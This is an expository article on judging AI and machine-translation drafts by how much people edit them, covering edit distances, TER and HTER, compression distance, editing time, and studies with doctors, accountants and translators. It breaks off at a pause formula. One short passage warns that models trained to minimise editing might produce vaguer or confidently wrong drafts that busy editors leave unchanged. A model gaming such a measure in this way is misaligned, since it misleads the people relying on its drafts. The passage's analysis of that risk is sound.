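# Measuring the usefulness of AI outputs by how much people edit them

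## Editing effort as evidence that a draft was useful

Post-editing is the correction of a machine-made draft until it is fit for use. Professional translators have done it for decades, and doctors now do it with clinical notes and patient messages drafted by large language models. The process leaves a record of which words changed, which keys the editor pressed, and how long the job took. Researchers use these records to judge the system that wrote the draft. The reasoning is that a draft that needed little work was useful, and that editing effort is better evidence of a draft's worth than a score someone gave it.

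In *Editing with AI*, a study at an eye hospital in India, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists to answer common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a draft by the language model GPT-4o. One question was whether doctors put a needle in the eye. The draft began, "No, a needle is not put into your eye during cataract surgery." One doctor corrected this error, writing instead, "Yes, needles are used in a standard way for some steps in cataract surgery."

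A colleague could instead have rated that draft, meaning given it a score. Sharma and colleagues had doctors score finished answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, and the same scale would work for drafts. A 2 for accuracy would show that something was wrong, but not what it was or how long it would take to fix. A preference, meaning a person's choice of the best of two or more outputs, would show even less. It would show only whether the person thought this draft was better than another, and both might be unfit to send. The edit log contains the replaced sentence, the seconds spent and a count of changes. Turning the draft's sentence into the doctor's takes at least twelve single-word changes.

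A second doctor, who was editing by giving the model instructions, responded to the same question by telling it to "remove the first sentence". Deleting that twelve-word sentence also counts as twelve changes, even though the first doctor's patient would learn that surgeons use needles and the second's would get no direct answer.

### Where the study of post-editing came from

The idea of post-editing machine translations is older than any working translation program. In 1950 Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, proposed placing human editors before and after the machine (Hutchins 1997, *Looking back to 1952*). He expected computers to manage only word-for-word substitution, so someone would have to pick the right equivalent for each word from a list of candidates. The "post" in "post-editing" comes from early systems, in which a sender submitted a text,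 waited for the translation and edited it afterwards (O'Brien 2022, *How to deal with errors in machine translation*).

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, whose 1966 report ended most American funding for machine translation, treated the need for post-editing as a sign that the technology had failed. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes a small study in the report's appendices, in which translators translated excerpts from a Russian book on cybernetics and also corrected a machine translation of one excerpt. Eight found post-editing harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. The committee chose to quote at length a translator who had spent at least as much time editing as a fresh translation would have taken.

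Few people had studied what editors were thinking as they worked before Hans Krings's German thesis of 1994, which Geoffrey Koby edited in English as *Repairing Texts* in 2001. Krings had translators correct the output of two commercial translation systems, often while saying their thoughts aloud. The set-up looks dated now, since the editors worked in pencil on paper printouts, as Kittredge (2002) notes in a review of the book. But Krings's division of post-editing effort into technical, temporal and cognitive effort has lasted.

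### Kinds of effort

Technical effort is the mechanical work of inserting, deleting, replacing and moving text in the draft. Software can log every keystroke. Without a log, researchers estimate technical effort by edit distance, the smallest number of permitted changes that turns one text into another. They most often use Translation Edit Rate (TER), which divides the number of word changes by the length of the text. Temporal effort is the time spent on the draft, often measured in seconds per word.

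Cognitive effort is the mental work of reading, judging and planning changes. Nunes Vieira (2017) points out in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation* that, unlike time, it can't be measured directly. Researchers infer it from signs such as pauses in typing or the editor's eye movements.

Krings thought that technical and cognitive effort combine to produce temporal effort. Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, warn against treating total time as thinking time plus typing time, because editors think while they type. Thinking can slow their typing slightly, stop it, or have no effect on it.

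Another measure is perceived effort, a kind of rating in which a person says how much editing a draft needs or needed, instead of how good it is. *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, by Moorkens, describes an experiment in which translators predicted the effort from reading alone. At least two weeks before editing any of the machine-translated sentences, they marked each one red (retranslate completely), amber (some editing, but still quicker than retranslating) or green (little or no editing). Nunes Vieira instead asked editors to recall their effort, rating it on a nine-point scale immediately after editing each sentence.

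### Usefulness and validity

A draft's usefulness is the human effort it saves in reaching a result of a stated quality, compared with working without the draft. None of these efforts is the same as that saving.

A draft that needs no correction may still save no time. One ophthalmologist in Sharma and colleagues' study said that if a patient asked about swimming after surgery, he would simply answer "no". A polished paragraph making the same point might need no edits, but he would take longer to read it than to type his own answer.

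The "stated quality" matters because it determines which faults count. Translation firms distinguish light post-editing, which aims for a text that readers can merely understand, from full post-editing, which aims for quality comparable to human translation. O'Brien gives the example of a sentence in which teachers "could be training to integrate languages" in "early learn settings". Full post-editing would require two quick fixes, while an editor following the light guidelines would probably change nothing. The number of edits therefore depends on the editor's instructions as well as on the draft.

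Whether such a count measures usefulness is a question of validity, which in educational and psychological testing means the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is supposed to measure. Shepard (2016) describes a consensus, set down in the joint standards of three American professional bodies, that a test is valid for specific purposes rather than in general. An edit count might be good evidence of how much an editor typed, weaker evidence of how tired the editor was, and poor evidence of whether the patient received sound advice.

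### How to read a correlation

Much of the evidence consists of correlation coefficients, which range from −1 to 1 and show how closely two measures move together. A coefficient near zero means there is little consistent relation. A negative one means that one measure falls as the other rises, as should happen with quality ratings and editing time. Pearson's coefficient captures how closely the data follow a straight line, so one extreme value can distort it, such as the editing time for a sentence interrupted by a phone call. Two of Moorkens's participants answered the phone while editing, against instructions. Spearman's coefficient uses only the rank order of the values. Kendall's is the share of all pairs of items that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

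If five drafts rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by number of edits and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 by editing time, Spearman's coefficient is 0.8. The two measures agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs of drafts and disagree on two, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.6. Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values on the same data, so a reader who compares a Kendall figure from one study with a Spearman figure from another can easily mistake a difference between the coefficients for a difference between the studies' results. A high coefficient also doesn't show that the drafts saved time, because the two rankings could match perfectly even if every draft took longer to repair than to write from scratch.

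### The argument for measuring edits

Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out the claims that people base on a score as an argument, with its inferences and assumptions in view, and then asking how plausible each one is. A practical guide to Kane's framework, *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, advises putting most of the evidence-gathering into the most questionable assumptions. Laid out this way, the case for edit-based measurement has five premises:

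1. Recorded edits reflect the effort that the editor spent.
2. Less effort spent on a draft means more work saved.
3. Editing leaves the text right, so the edits reveal the draft's faults.
4. Ratings and preferences track usefulness less well than edits do.
5. These relations survive when developers select or train models on the measure.

Recorded edits clearly reflect some of the editor's effort, but it is unclear how much they miss. Lacruz and colleagues describe an editor who starts to change a sentence, then changes their mind and restores the original. The edit distance between the draft and the final text is then zero. A keystroke log would record the typing, but not the work of reading and checking a passage that needs no changes. Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver (2023), in *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort*, stress that cognitive processes continue even when the editor presses no keys.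 One of the ophthalmologists complained of "a maze of information" in the drafts, with eight lines to read before he could decide what to add, where to add it and what to delete.

Low editing effort doesn't by itself show that a draft saved work, because the saving also depends on how long the editor would have taken to write without it. For Lacruz and colleagues, machine translation is best, from an individual editor's point of view, when post-editing takes that editor the least effort. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to replies to patients. It estimates how much a clinician would have to add to and remove from a draft to match an expert's reply, and treats a closer match as a lighter editing load, assuming that additions and deletions count equally. Holding the quality of the final reply fixed seems right, but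 the score leaves out the time the clinician would have needed to write the reply from scratch. This omission hardly matters when comparing rival drafts of one message, because that time is the same for all of them and the draft that takes less effort to edit saves more. But the time varies across messages, and anyone deciding whether to use drafts at all needs to compare it with the time spent editing.

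Measuring usefulness by edits also assumes that the edited text is right. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes expert edits as attractive because clinics collect them routinely and they reveal the gaps between what a model produced and what a clinician would accept. But a clinician may accept text without thinking it is right. One ophthalmologist left in a draft's advice that patients could wash their heads after one week, although he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". His edit log does not record the disagreement.

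Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952, had the same worry. He feared that some translations would "make sense but the wrong sense" and that the editor would have no way to find out. In 1997, Hutchins judged that the danger had proved smaller in practice than Bar-Hillel imagined. Bar-Hillel was picturing an editor who could not read the source language, which made the problem worse. But the systems Hutchins knew wrote clumsily, and editors may be more likely to recheck a clumsy sentence than a fluent one.

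People also edit drafts when the model made no avoidable mistake. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a doctor who adds recent laboratory results that were missing from the model's inputs. They treat edits that reflect personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points over prose, as a separate category.

Edits could be flawed evidence of usefulness and still be better than the alternatives. Lacruz and colleagues argue that people form judgments of quality by reflecting outside the editing process, and that these judgments may miss much of what the editor goes through. O'Brien considers effort potentially more informative than a tally of errors, because it shows how hard the output is to work with. However, a count of changed words ignores how serious an error is. A rater can mark the needle answer down heavily for misinforming a patient about surgery, but a word count gives that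 error no more weight than a redundant closing line of the same length, and the ophthalmologists cut many such lines.

Developers can also use the amount of editing to choose between models, or train a model to reduce it. Better drafts would reduce editing, but so might vaguer drafts, which give an editor less to object to, or confident ones that a busy doctor leaves unedited. The amount of editing could then keep falling after usefulness had stopped rising.

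The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If edits reflect effort but low effort does not mean that the draft saved work, an edit count still measures labour, and a translation agency could use it to set pay. If editors let errors through, the draft may save time but leave errors in the final text that the log does not record. The next sections examine each premise, starting with what an edit count measures.

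## Edit distance: counting what was changed

A researcher can count edits without observing the editor, using only saved copies of the draft and the version the editor approved, and a program that calculates the edit distance between them. The count depends on which changes the program permits and how much weight it gives each one, and many measures divide the count by the length of the text. These choices affect how closely the result reflects the editor's work.

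### Levenshtein distance

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced the simplest common measure in 1965, for work on error-correcting codes. Levenshtein distance counts each insertion, deletion, or substitution as one change. The units can be characters or words. Changing "form" to "from" counts as two changes in characters, because two letters are in the wrong place, and one change in words.

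A program finds the minimum by solving smaller versions of the problem first. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i units of the draft and the first j units of the edited text. The last step of the cheapest route must delete a unit, insert one, or pair the two final units with each other, so:

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c

Here c is 0 if the two final units are the same and 1 if they differ. If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other. The program starts from these values, fills in a grid, and reads the answer from the last cell.

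Researchers still use edit distance to study text from language models. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) uses a length-adjusted Levenshtein distance between a summary and its edited version as a proxy for the user's editing effort. It counts the distance in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, which are often shorter than a word. The measure is practical because a program can score hundreds of pairs of texts more cheaply and consistently than a person can.

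### Translation Edit Rate

Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text. In 2006, Snover, Dorr and colleagues added one in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. Their metric, TER, allows insertions, deletions and substitutions of single words, plus shifts, which move a run of consecutive words to another place. A shift counts as one edit, however long the run is and however far it moves.

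TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the reference texts

A reference text is an answer that someone wrote independently of the draft. If there are several, the program counts the edits needed to turn the draft into the closest one. Punctuation marks count as words.

In Snover and colleagues' example, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The machine's version is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Moving "this week" is one shift, changing "the Saudis" to "Saudi Arabia" takes two substitutions, and adding "American" is one insertion. Four edits divided by the reference's thirteen words give a TER of 31%, even though the machine's sentence is fluent and the only information it leaves out is "American".

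Finding the best set of shifts would take too long on anything but short texts. The program instead makes whichever shift most reduces the remaining edits, and repeats this until no shift helps. A TER score can therefore be slightly higher than the true minimum.

HTER avoids penalising a draft for harmless differences in wording. It compares the draft with a corrected version of that same draft:

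HTER = number of edits from draft to corrected version ÷ number of words in the corrected version

Most readers will encounter this form. Snover and colleagues instead divided by the average length of the independent references, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise lower the score by writing long corrections. They also coached their annotators to find the correction that needed the fewest edits, and the editing tool showed a running count. Editors at a translation agency don't get this coaching and have no reason to care about the count. HTER taken from ordinary post-editing therefore measures the distance to whatever version the editor wrote, which may take many more edits to reach than the nearest acceptable one.

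### A missing "not" and a clumsy sentence

*Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples in which HTER doesn't reflect how serious an error is. In one, the machine translation reads "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" The original was a warning, and the corrected version begins "Do not buy". Inserting "not" is one edit, and the corrected sentence has nine words and two punctuation marks, so the translation's HTER is 1/11, or 9%.

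The other translation reads "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last." The corrected version is "The battery lasts 6 hours and it can be fully recharged in 30 minutes." A customer would understand the draft without much trouble. Scarton and colleagues say the repair takes at least five word-level edits. Five is a safe minimum because the corrected version is five units longer, counting punctuation, and it would give an HTER of 5/15, or 33%. However, matching the corrected version exactly takes one shift, to move "30 minutes" to the end, plus six substitutions and five insertions. Those twelve edits give an HTER of 80%.

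The understandable battery sentence scores almost nine times worse than the translation that tells customers to buy something they should avoid. This accurately reflects the typing involved, since adding "not" takes a second once the editor has noticed that it is missing. But the English reads well without it, so the editor has to check the sentence against the original to notice the problem, and HTER doesn't count that checking. If the editor misses the error, the HTER is zero, the same as for a flawless translation. Some newer scoring methods use manual adjustments to compensate. For example, *LocQE* (2026) adds a fixed penalty for corrections to numbers and web addresses.

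The battery sentence also shows how much the editor's instructions can affect HTER. An editor following light guidelines might write "Six-hour battery, 30 minutes to full charge." That takes one substitution and one deletion, and the result has nine units, so HTER falls from 80% to 22%. Comparing two translation systems by HTER therefore requires editors who followed the same instructions, and preferably the same editors for both systems.

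### The shortest route and the editor's route

An edit distance is the smallest number of edits that turns one text into another, and editors rarely make so few. Góis, Cho and Martins (2020), in *Learning Non-Monotonic Automatic Post-Editing of Translations from Human Orderings*, measured the difference. They used keystroke logs of people correcting German machine translations of 16,068 English sentences about information technology. They converted the logs into word-level insertions and deletions, counting a replacement as one of each. Among the sentences that editors changed, they made an average of 14.48 insertions and deletions, where the minimum averaged 6.6.

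Some of the extra work is trivial. One sentence needed only twelve actions, but the editor took fourteen because they deleted the full stop and retyped it. Góis and colleagues suggest that editors also hesitate, adding words and then deleting them.

Even a count of word-level actions leaves out the work of moving the cursor to the text that needs editing. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), 28% of translators' keystrokes during post-editing only moved the cursor, 26% deleted text, and less than half typed anything. When the translators worked from scratch, 77% of keystrokes typed text and only 8% moved the cursor. Keystroke logs can also miss work. The tool in Scarton and colleagues' study recorded the keyboard but not the mouse, and they suspect that one of their five translators did much of the work with the mouse.

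do Carmo (2019), in *Edit distances do not describe editing*, concludes that researchers should not use edit distances to describe the editing process at all. The objection is strongest where money is involved. According to do Carmo and Kanojia (2024), in *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks*, the belief that edit distance tracks effort affects the rates that translators receive. An agency that paid by the shortest route would have paid Góis and colleagues' editors for fewer than half of their actions.

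For judging the draft, though, counting only the shortest route from the draft to the final text is fairer to the system in one respect, because it leaves out edits the draft didn't cause, such as a retyped full stop. But it also misses some hesitation that is the draft's fault, as when an editor tries three ways to repair a garbled clause.

### Moved, pasted and rewritten text

Researchers developed TER for single translated sentences. Language models draft letters, reports and essays, and people edit those in larger pieces.

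Suppose an editor swaps two 100-word paragraphs that have no words in common. The Levenshtein distance in words is 200, the same as if the editor had replaced both paragraphs with 200 new words. TER should count the swap as a single shift. But *TRANSLATION ERROR RATE (TER) 0.10.0* (Snover, Wang and Matsoukas, 2007) documents a program that, by default, limits shifts to a distance of 50 words. Moving one paragraph past the other is a shift of 100 words, so the program also treats the swap as a rewrite. It also ignores capital letters by default, although the original definition of TER counts a wrong capital as an edit, so two studies can report different TER scores for identical texts.

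Pasting causes a similar problem. An editor who pastes an 80-word passage from a guideline into a draft presses only a few keys, but a word-level count rises by 80.

Word counts instead understate the work when a short change alters an argument. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang et al., 2026) gives the example of a writer who adds "only under low-noise conditions" to the sentence "These results suggest that the model improves performance". To insert those four words, the writer has to go back to the experiment, work out where the claim stops holding and check that the rest of the text still agrees. Someone who rewords an argument without changing it may replace most of the text with much less thought. *MindCopilot* proposes a distance that gives more weight to changes of fact and reasoning, but moved and pasted text can be dealt with without judging meaning.

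### Compression distance

The solution comes from genetics. Long stretches of DNA often move or duplicate as a block, and a letter-by-letter comparison makes the sequences look far more different than they are. Ergun, Muthukrishnan and Sahinalp studied how to compare sequences when whole segments can move. Calculating the exact answer is impractical for long sequences, but they found a fast method whose answer is always within a constant factor of the exact one.

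Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, apply this approach to edited drafts. They use Lempel-Ziv 77, a compression algorithm that reads a text from left to right and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase is the longest string, starting at the current position, that has already occurred earlier. If the next character is new, it becomes a phrase by itself. A repetitive text therefore needs few phrases. Writing LZ for the number of phrases, S for the draft and T for the edited text, the distance is:

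d(S → T) = LZ(S|T) − LZ(S)

S|T is the draft, a dividing mark, and then the edited text. The subtraction gives the number of phrases needed to describe the edited text to someone who already has the draft.

In the draft "abcdef", all six letters are new, so LZ(S) is 6. If an editor swaps the two halves to get "defabc", the combined text is "abcdef|defabc". Its first six phrases are the single letters, the seventh is the dividing mark, and the last two are "def" and "abc", which have both already occurred. That makes nine phrases, so the distance is 9 − 6 = 3.

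| Edited version of "abcdef" | Phrases after the draft | Compression distance | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcdef (no change) | \|, abcdef | 2 | 0 |
| defabc (halves swapped) | \|, def, abc | 3 | 6 |
| abcxyz (three new letters) | \|, abc, x, y, z | 5 | 3 |
| abc (second half cut) | \|, abc | 2 | 3 |

Swapping the halves would still give a distance of 3 if each were a paragraph long and the first contained no repetition. New text adds a lot to the distance because the program has to build it from small pieces.

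The last row shows a weakness. Cutting the end off a draft gives a distance no higher than leaving the draft alone, because the remaining text is a single string that already occurs in the draft. That suits an editor who selects three paragraphs and deletes them, but it suits less well the ophthalmologists in Sharma and colleagues' study, who complained about having to read through long drafts to decide what to remove.

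### The accounting experiment

To test the measure, Devatine and Abraham took 200 accounting questions in French from a company's private collection, each with an answer by an expert. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in early 2024, drafted a new answer to each question without seeing the expert's. Four accounting specialists, who could see the expert answers, then each corrected all 200 drafts, producing 800 edited answers. The researchers timed each edit from when the specialist received the draft to when they submitted the corrected version.

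The specialists could paste from the expert answers. To allow for this, Devatine and Abraham calculated every measure twice, once comparing the edited answer with the draft alone and once comparing it with the draft and the expert answer joined together. These are the Pearson correlations with editing time:

| Measure | Draft alone | Draft plus expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 |
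| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CharacTER (a character-level relative of TER) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| BLEU (overlap in short word sequences) | −0.62 | −0.47 |

BLEU is negative because it measures similarity.

Comparing 0.81 with 0.59 favours compression distance most, but it is unfair because joining the expert answer to the draft helps measures that can recognise a pasted passage and makes others less accurate. If a specialist approves a 300-word draft unchanged and the expert answer has 200 words, the word-level Levenshtein distance from the joined text is 200, because the program has to delete the whole expert answer, which was never in the draft. The drop from 0.68 to 0.59 may reflect these imaginary deletions rather than any failure to follow the editing. A better comparison gives each measure the input that suits it best, and the coefficients are then 0.81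 and 0.68. Squaring them shows that a straight line through the data would account for 66% and 46% of the variation in time, respectively.

That is still a real advantage, and it fits the explanation that the specialists were pasting. When the program had only the draft, the advantage almost disappeared (0.71 against 0.68).

Compression distance's advantage also disappears on other data. Devatine and Abraham repeated the analysis on Scarton and colleagues' data, in which five professional translators each corrected 1,047 English–Spanish segments. Compression distance and Levenshtein distance both correlated with editing time at between 0.55 and 0.73, depending on the translator. Devatine and Abraham also predicted the time of each edit from the five edits with the most similar scores. Levenshtein distance accounted for 29% of the variation in time and compression distance for 22%, although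 they describe compression distance as the better predictor in their discussion. The translators' software did not support moving blocks of text, so compression distance had little chance to do better.

Fang and colleagues found the same thing in 2026 with logs from CoAuthor, a dataset of people revising a language model's suggestions as they write. The Pearson correlation with editing time was 0.582 for compression distance and 0.587 for Levenshtein distance. So far, compression distance has shown an advantage in one setting, where editors could paste from a text that the researchers also had. That setting is common in offices, where people answer questions using manuals and old emails, but researchers often won't know which document the editor used.

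Devatine and Abraham also asked the language model to edit its own drafts, sometimes with an instruction to take as little time as possible. The hurried edits had smaller compression distances, which they interpret as a sign that language models implicitly understand editing speed. A simpler explanation seems to be that a model changes less of the text when told to hurry.

### What dividing by length does

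TER's correlation of 0.28 may be low partly because TER is a rate, while the editing times in this study are totals. The compression and Levenshtein distances are also totals.

Suppose an editor changes five words of a ten-word sentence in 30 seconds and eight words of a forty-word sentence in 60 seconds. The long sentence took more edits and more time. But HTER divides edits by length, so it is higher for the short sentence (50%) than for the long one (20%). Time per word is also higher for the short sentence, at 3 seconds against 1.5. For the same editing, then, HTER ranks the sentences in the same order as time per word and in the opposite order from total time.

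The Spanish translations allow a rough test because two teams analysed the same edits in different ways. Devatine and Abraham compared TER with total editing time and found correlations between 0.26 and 0.38 for the five translators. Scarton and colleagues compared HTER, which here also compares the draft with the corrected version, with seconds per word and found correlations between 0.58 and 0.71.

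The two teams also used different coefficients, Pearson's in the weaker result and Spearman's in the stronger, so we can't attribute the whole increase to dividing the times by length. Fang and colleagues report both coefficients for their own data, where Spearman's was about 0.1 higher for Levenshtein and compression distance. The increase for TER was about 0.3 for every translator. If the choice of coefficient mattered about as much in the Spanish data, most of the increase came from dividing by length.

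Devatine and Abraham's other results for the translations support this. They tested six measures that are rates or similarity scores rather than totals, including TER, CharacTER and BLEU. In absolute value, the correlations of these six with total time were all between 0.25 and 0.41, while those of both totals were 0.55 or above. The six probably did worse because they do not grow with the length of the text, as editing time does. It is unlikely that such different measures are all bad at detecting edits.

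Normalisation explains much less of the results for the accounting answers. With the draft alone, CharacTER and BLEU, neither of which is a total, both had correlations of 0.62 in absolute value, close to Levenshtein distance at 0.68. TER reached only 0.42, so something other than normalisation must have lowered its correlation. One possible cause is how TER scores heavy cuts. If a doctor reduces a 60-word paragraph about swimming to the word "No", which the paragraph already contained, TER divides 59 deletions by one remaining word and gives 5,900%. Removing 59 words from a 600-word letter gives 11%. A few scores as high as 5,900% could distort a Pearson correlation. Devatine and Abraham have released the individual edits, which could be checked for such cuts by the accountants.

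Measures that aren't normalised for length also have an advantage in predicting total editing time. Longer texts take longer to read and contain more to change, so total edits and total time would rise together even if editors changed words at random. If the number of words in a draft predicted editing time nearly as well as Levenshtein distance did, a correlation of 0.68 would be less impressive than it looks. Devatine and Abraham's tables include neither the correlation for length alone nor the one for TER's edit count before it is divided by length, so the accounting study doesn't show how much of any measure's success comes from length.

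Rates are also erratic on very short texts. Changing one word in a two-word button label gives an HTER of 50%, which in a full paragraph would mean extensive rewriting. *LocQE* avoids TER because its material contains many short segments.

A total is the right figure for estimating how long a job will take, and a rate is right for comparing the quality of drafts of different lengths. The choice is harder when comparing language models, because two models answering the same email can produce drafts of very different lengths. In translation, the source text largely fixes the length of the result, so dividing by length treats systems about equally. Suppose an editor makes 40 changes to a concise model's draft to reach a 200-word reply, and 60 changes to a wordy model's draft to reach a 600-word reply. HTER is 20% for the concise model and 10% for the wordy one. The wordy model gets the better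 HTER, although its draft needed more changes and gave the editor three times as much to read.

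## Editing time and mental effort

Editing time includes time spent checking sentences that need no change, which an edit count leaves out. Researchers have begun to use it outside translation too. *Time Is Effort* (2025), for example, evaluates grammar-correction tools by estimating how long a person would need to correct their output. But time is harder to record than edits, because it requires software that runs while the editor works. The recorded time also includes whatever else the editor did in that period.

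### Recording time

Translation software divides a text into segments, usually about a sentence long, and can log when the editor enters and confirms each one. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) also logged when the editor first changed each segment. They call the time between entering a segment and first changing it "think time".

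Breaks can cause large errors in time measurements. Zouhar and colleagues asked their editors to rest only between documents, yet one measurement was 1,482 seconds per word, or nearly 25 minutes. They limited think time to ten seconds per word, which still allows more than four minutes before the first edit in a segment of average length (25 words). They warn that the choice of filter significantly affects the results. In *QE4PE*, however, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) removed gaps of more than five minutes and report that their findings did not depend on doing so.

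*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023), the largest study of editing speed, used software that deletes any period of more than two minutes without activity. The measured time can therefore include a 90-second phone call but omit three minutes spent searching a medical dictionary. Omitting the search is the more worrying error, because a doubtful term in the draft may have prompted the search.

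Editing time also depends heavily on the editor. Sarti and colleagues had 24 professionals correct machine translations of the same English documents, half working in Italian and half in Dutch. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included the identity of the editor and the segment, and 41% when it did not. Editors who were fast in a trial round stayed fast in later rounds. If different people edit two systems' drafts, any difference in editing time may mostly reflect differences between the editors.

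Even a good draft takes a long time to check. Zouhar and colleagues included a human translation among the machine drafts without identifying it. Editors spent 3.17 seconds per word on it, more than half of the 6.00 seconds they spent translating from scratch. They changed some of it, so that time includes editing as well as checking. Reading accounts for little of the time. At the reading speeds that Terribile cites, 200 to 330 words per minute, reading both the original and the translation takes 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per word. Most of the remaining time must have gone on comparing the two texts, deciding what to change and changing it.

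### Ninety million words

Terribile analysed the translation company TranslateMedia's records from January 2019 to mid-June 2021, which cover 90 million words, 879 linguists and 11 language pairs. The linguists translated about 66 million of the words themselves and post-edited machine translations of the other 24 million. Most of the texts were marketing material. The company wanted publishable quality for both kinds of work, and a second linguist revised every job.

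Post-editing was 66% faster on average, measured in words per hour. At that speed, a text of a given length takes about 40% less time. The change in speed ranged from a 130% gain for English to French to a 7% loss for English to Swedish.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the drafts, because the company's managers chose post-editing for jobs that seemed to suit it. Revision was also 38% faster on post-edited jobs, although the revisers' task was the same. Terribile suggests that revisers may have been less careful with post-edited work, or that it was better to begin with, perhaps because the original texts were simpler. Simpler texts would also explain part of the 66%.

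The results for English to Polish depend on whether a small number of very fast jobs are included. Across all jobs, post-editing was 18% faster than translation. Terribile then applied a standard rule for identifying extreme values, which removed 11% of the post-editing jobs. The removed jobs averaged 2,522 words per hour. The remaining post-editing jobs averaged 520 words per hour, compared with 544 for translation after the same filtering, so post-editing was 4% slower.

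Terribile concludes that post-editing reduced speed in 89% of tasks, but this overstates the result, which compares averages. The middle half of the Polish jobs ran from 290 to 860 words per hour with post-editing and from 270 to 870 without it, so many post-edited jobs must have been faster than the average translation. One fast job, at 9,721 words per hour, was almost certainly an error, because the editor would have been reading both texts at close to the maximum ordinary reading speed while changing about a fifth of the translation. But Terribile could not dismiss others, at 1,709 and 2,378 words per hour, as errors.

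### Speed, edits and pay

Terribile also calculated Kendall's coefficient between speed and edit distance, measured as the character-level Levenshtein distance as a percentage of the text. For edits to the machine's output alone, the coefficient was −0.37, so jobs with more edits tended to go more slowly. Leaving ties aside, the more heavily edited of two randomly chosen jobs would be the slower one about 68% of the time.

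Some of the text in these jobs came from a translation memory, a store of earlier translations that the software reuses for identical or similar sentences. When Terribile counted changes to these reused translations and to repeated sentences, the coefficient weakened to −0.19, which corresponds to the more heavily edited job being slower in about 60% of pairs. For English to Polish it was slightly positive (0.05), so the more heavily edited jobs were, if anything, faster. One possible reason is that the software locks exact matches, so editors can't change them, and copies each correction to every repetition of the sentence.

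Terribile's Kendall correlation of −0.37 looks weaker than the correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 that Scarton and colleagues found between HTER and seconds per word. The gap is partly due to the choice of coefficient, since a Kendall value of 0.37 often corresponds to a Spearman value just over 0.5. Scarton and colleagues also analysed each translator separately, while Terribile pooled hundreds of people who work at different speeds.

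Terribile rejects edit distance as a basis for editors' pay because it does not correlate strongly with time and is not a comprehensive measure of effort. The mismatches between edit distance and time would even out over a year of jobs if they were random, but an editor who specialises in texts that need a lot of checking and few corrections would lose money on every job and earn nothing for establishing that a sentence was already right. Terribile's times leave out long periods of research, so the correlation could be stronger or weaker with complete times. But that research is also work, and an agency that pays by edit distance doesn't pay for it.

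### Slow sentences with few edits

Koponen, Aziz and colleagues (2012), in *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, studied why a sentence can take a long time to edit even when the editor changes little. Eight editors corrected 1,484 Spanish translations that eight systems had produced from English sentences. For each editor, the researchers selected four sentences with a long editing time per word but a low HTER, and four of similar length and HTER that the same editor had finished in a short or average time. Neither length nor the amount of editing could therefore explain the difference in time between the 32 slow sentences and the 32 quicker ones.

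Wrong words were the most common problem in both groups, but the kinds differed. The slow sentences had more words that were the wrong part of speech or left in English, and more idioms translated literally. In one, "at odds" had become "en probabilidades" ("in probabilities"). Another system had turned Stanley Brand's surname into a commercial brand, and the German town of Bad Homburg became a "bad" Homburg. In the quicker sentences, more of the errors were correct words in the wrong form.

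Correcting a word's ending and replacing a mistranslated name can each take a single edit, and HTER counts them equally. But an editor can often see at once what the ending should be, whereas to repair "the brand of Stanley", the editor must first realise that the phrase refers to a person.

The study compared only 64 sentences, and some may have taken longer because of an interruption. But interruptions would probably have made the two groups look more alike, because they can happen during any kind of sentence.

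Koponen and colleagues also compared the measures with human judges' ranking of the eight systems. Spearman's coefficient was 0.95 for average editing time, 0.74 for HTER and 0.67 for keystrokes. With so few systems, a handful of changes in the order accounts for these differences, but time did match the human ranking most closely. However, when all eight editors corrected the same 20 translations, their HTER scores agreed more closely than their times. Time seems to reflect difficulties that edit counts miss, but it also depends more on who is editing.

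### Pauses

Researchers often treat time as a sign of mental effort. Lesznyák (2026) reasons in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* that a shorter processing time may mean the task was mentally easier. But an editor can spend a minute typing steadily or stuck on one phrase. Keystroke logs can help distinguish the two because they include the gaps between keystrokes.

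Lacruz and colleagues use the pause-to-word ratio:

pause-to-word ratio = number of pauses ÷ number of words in the edited segment

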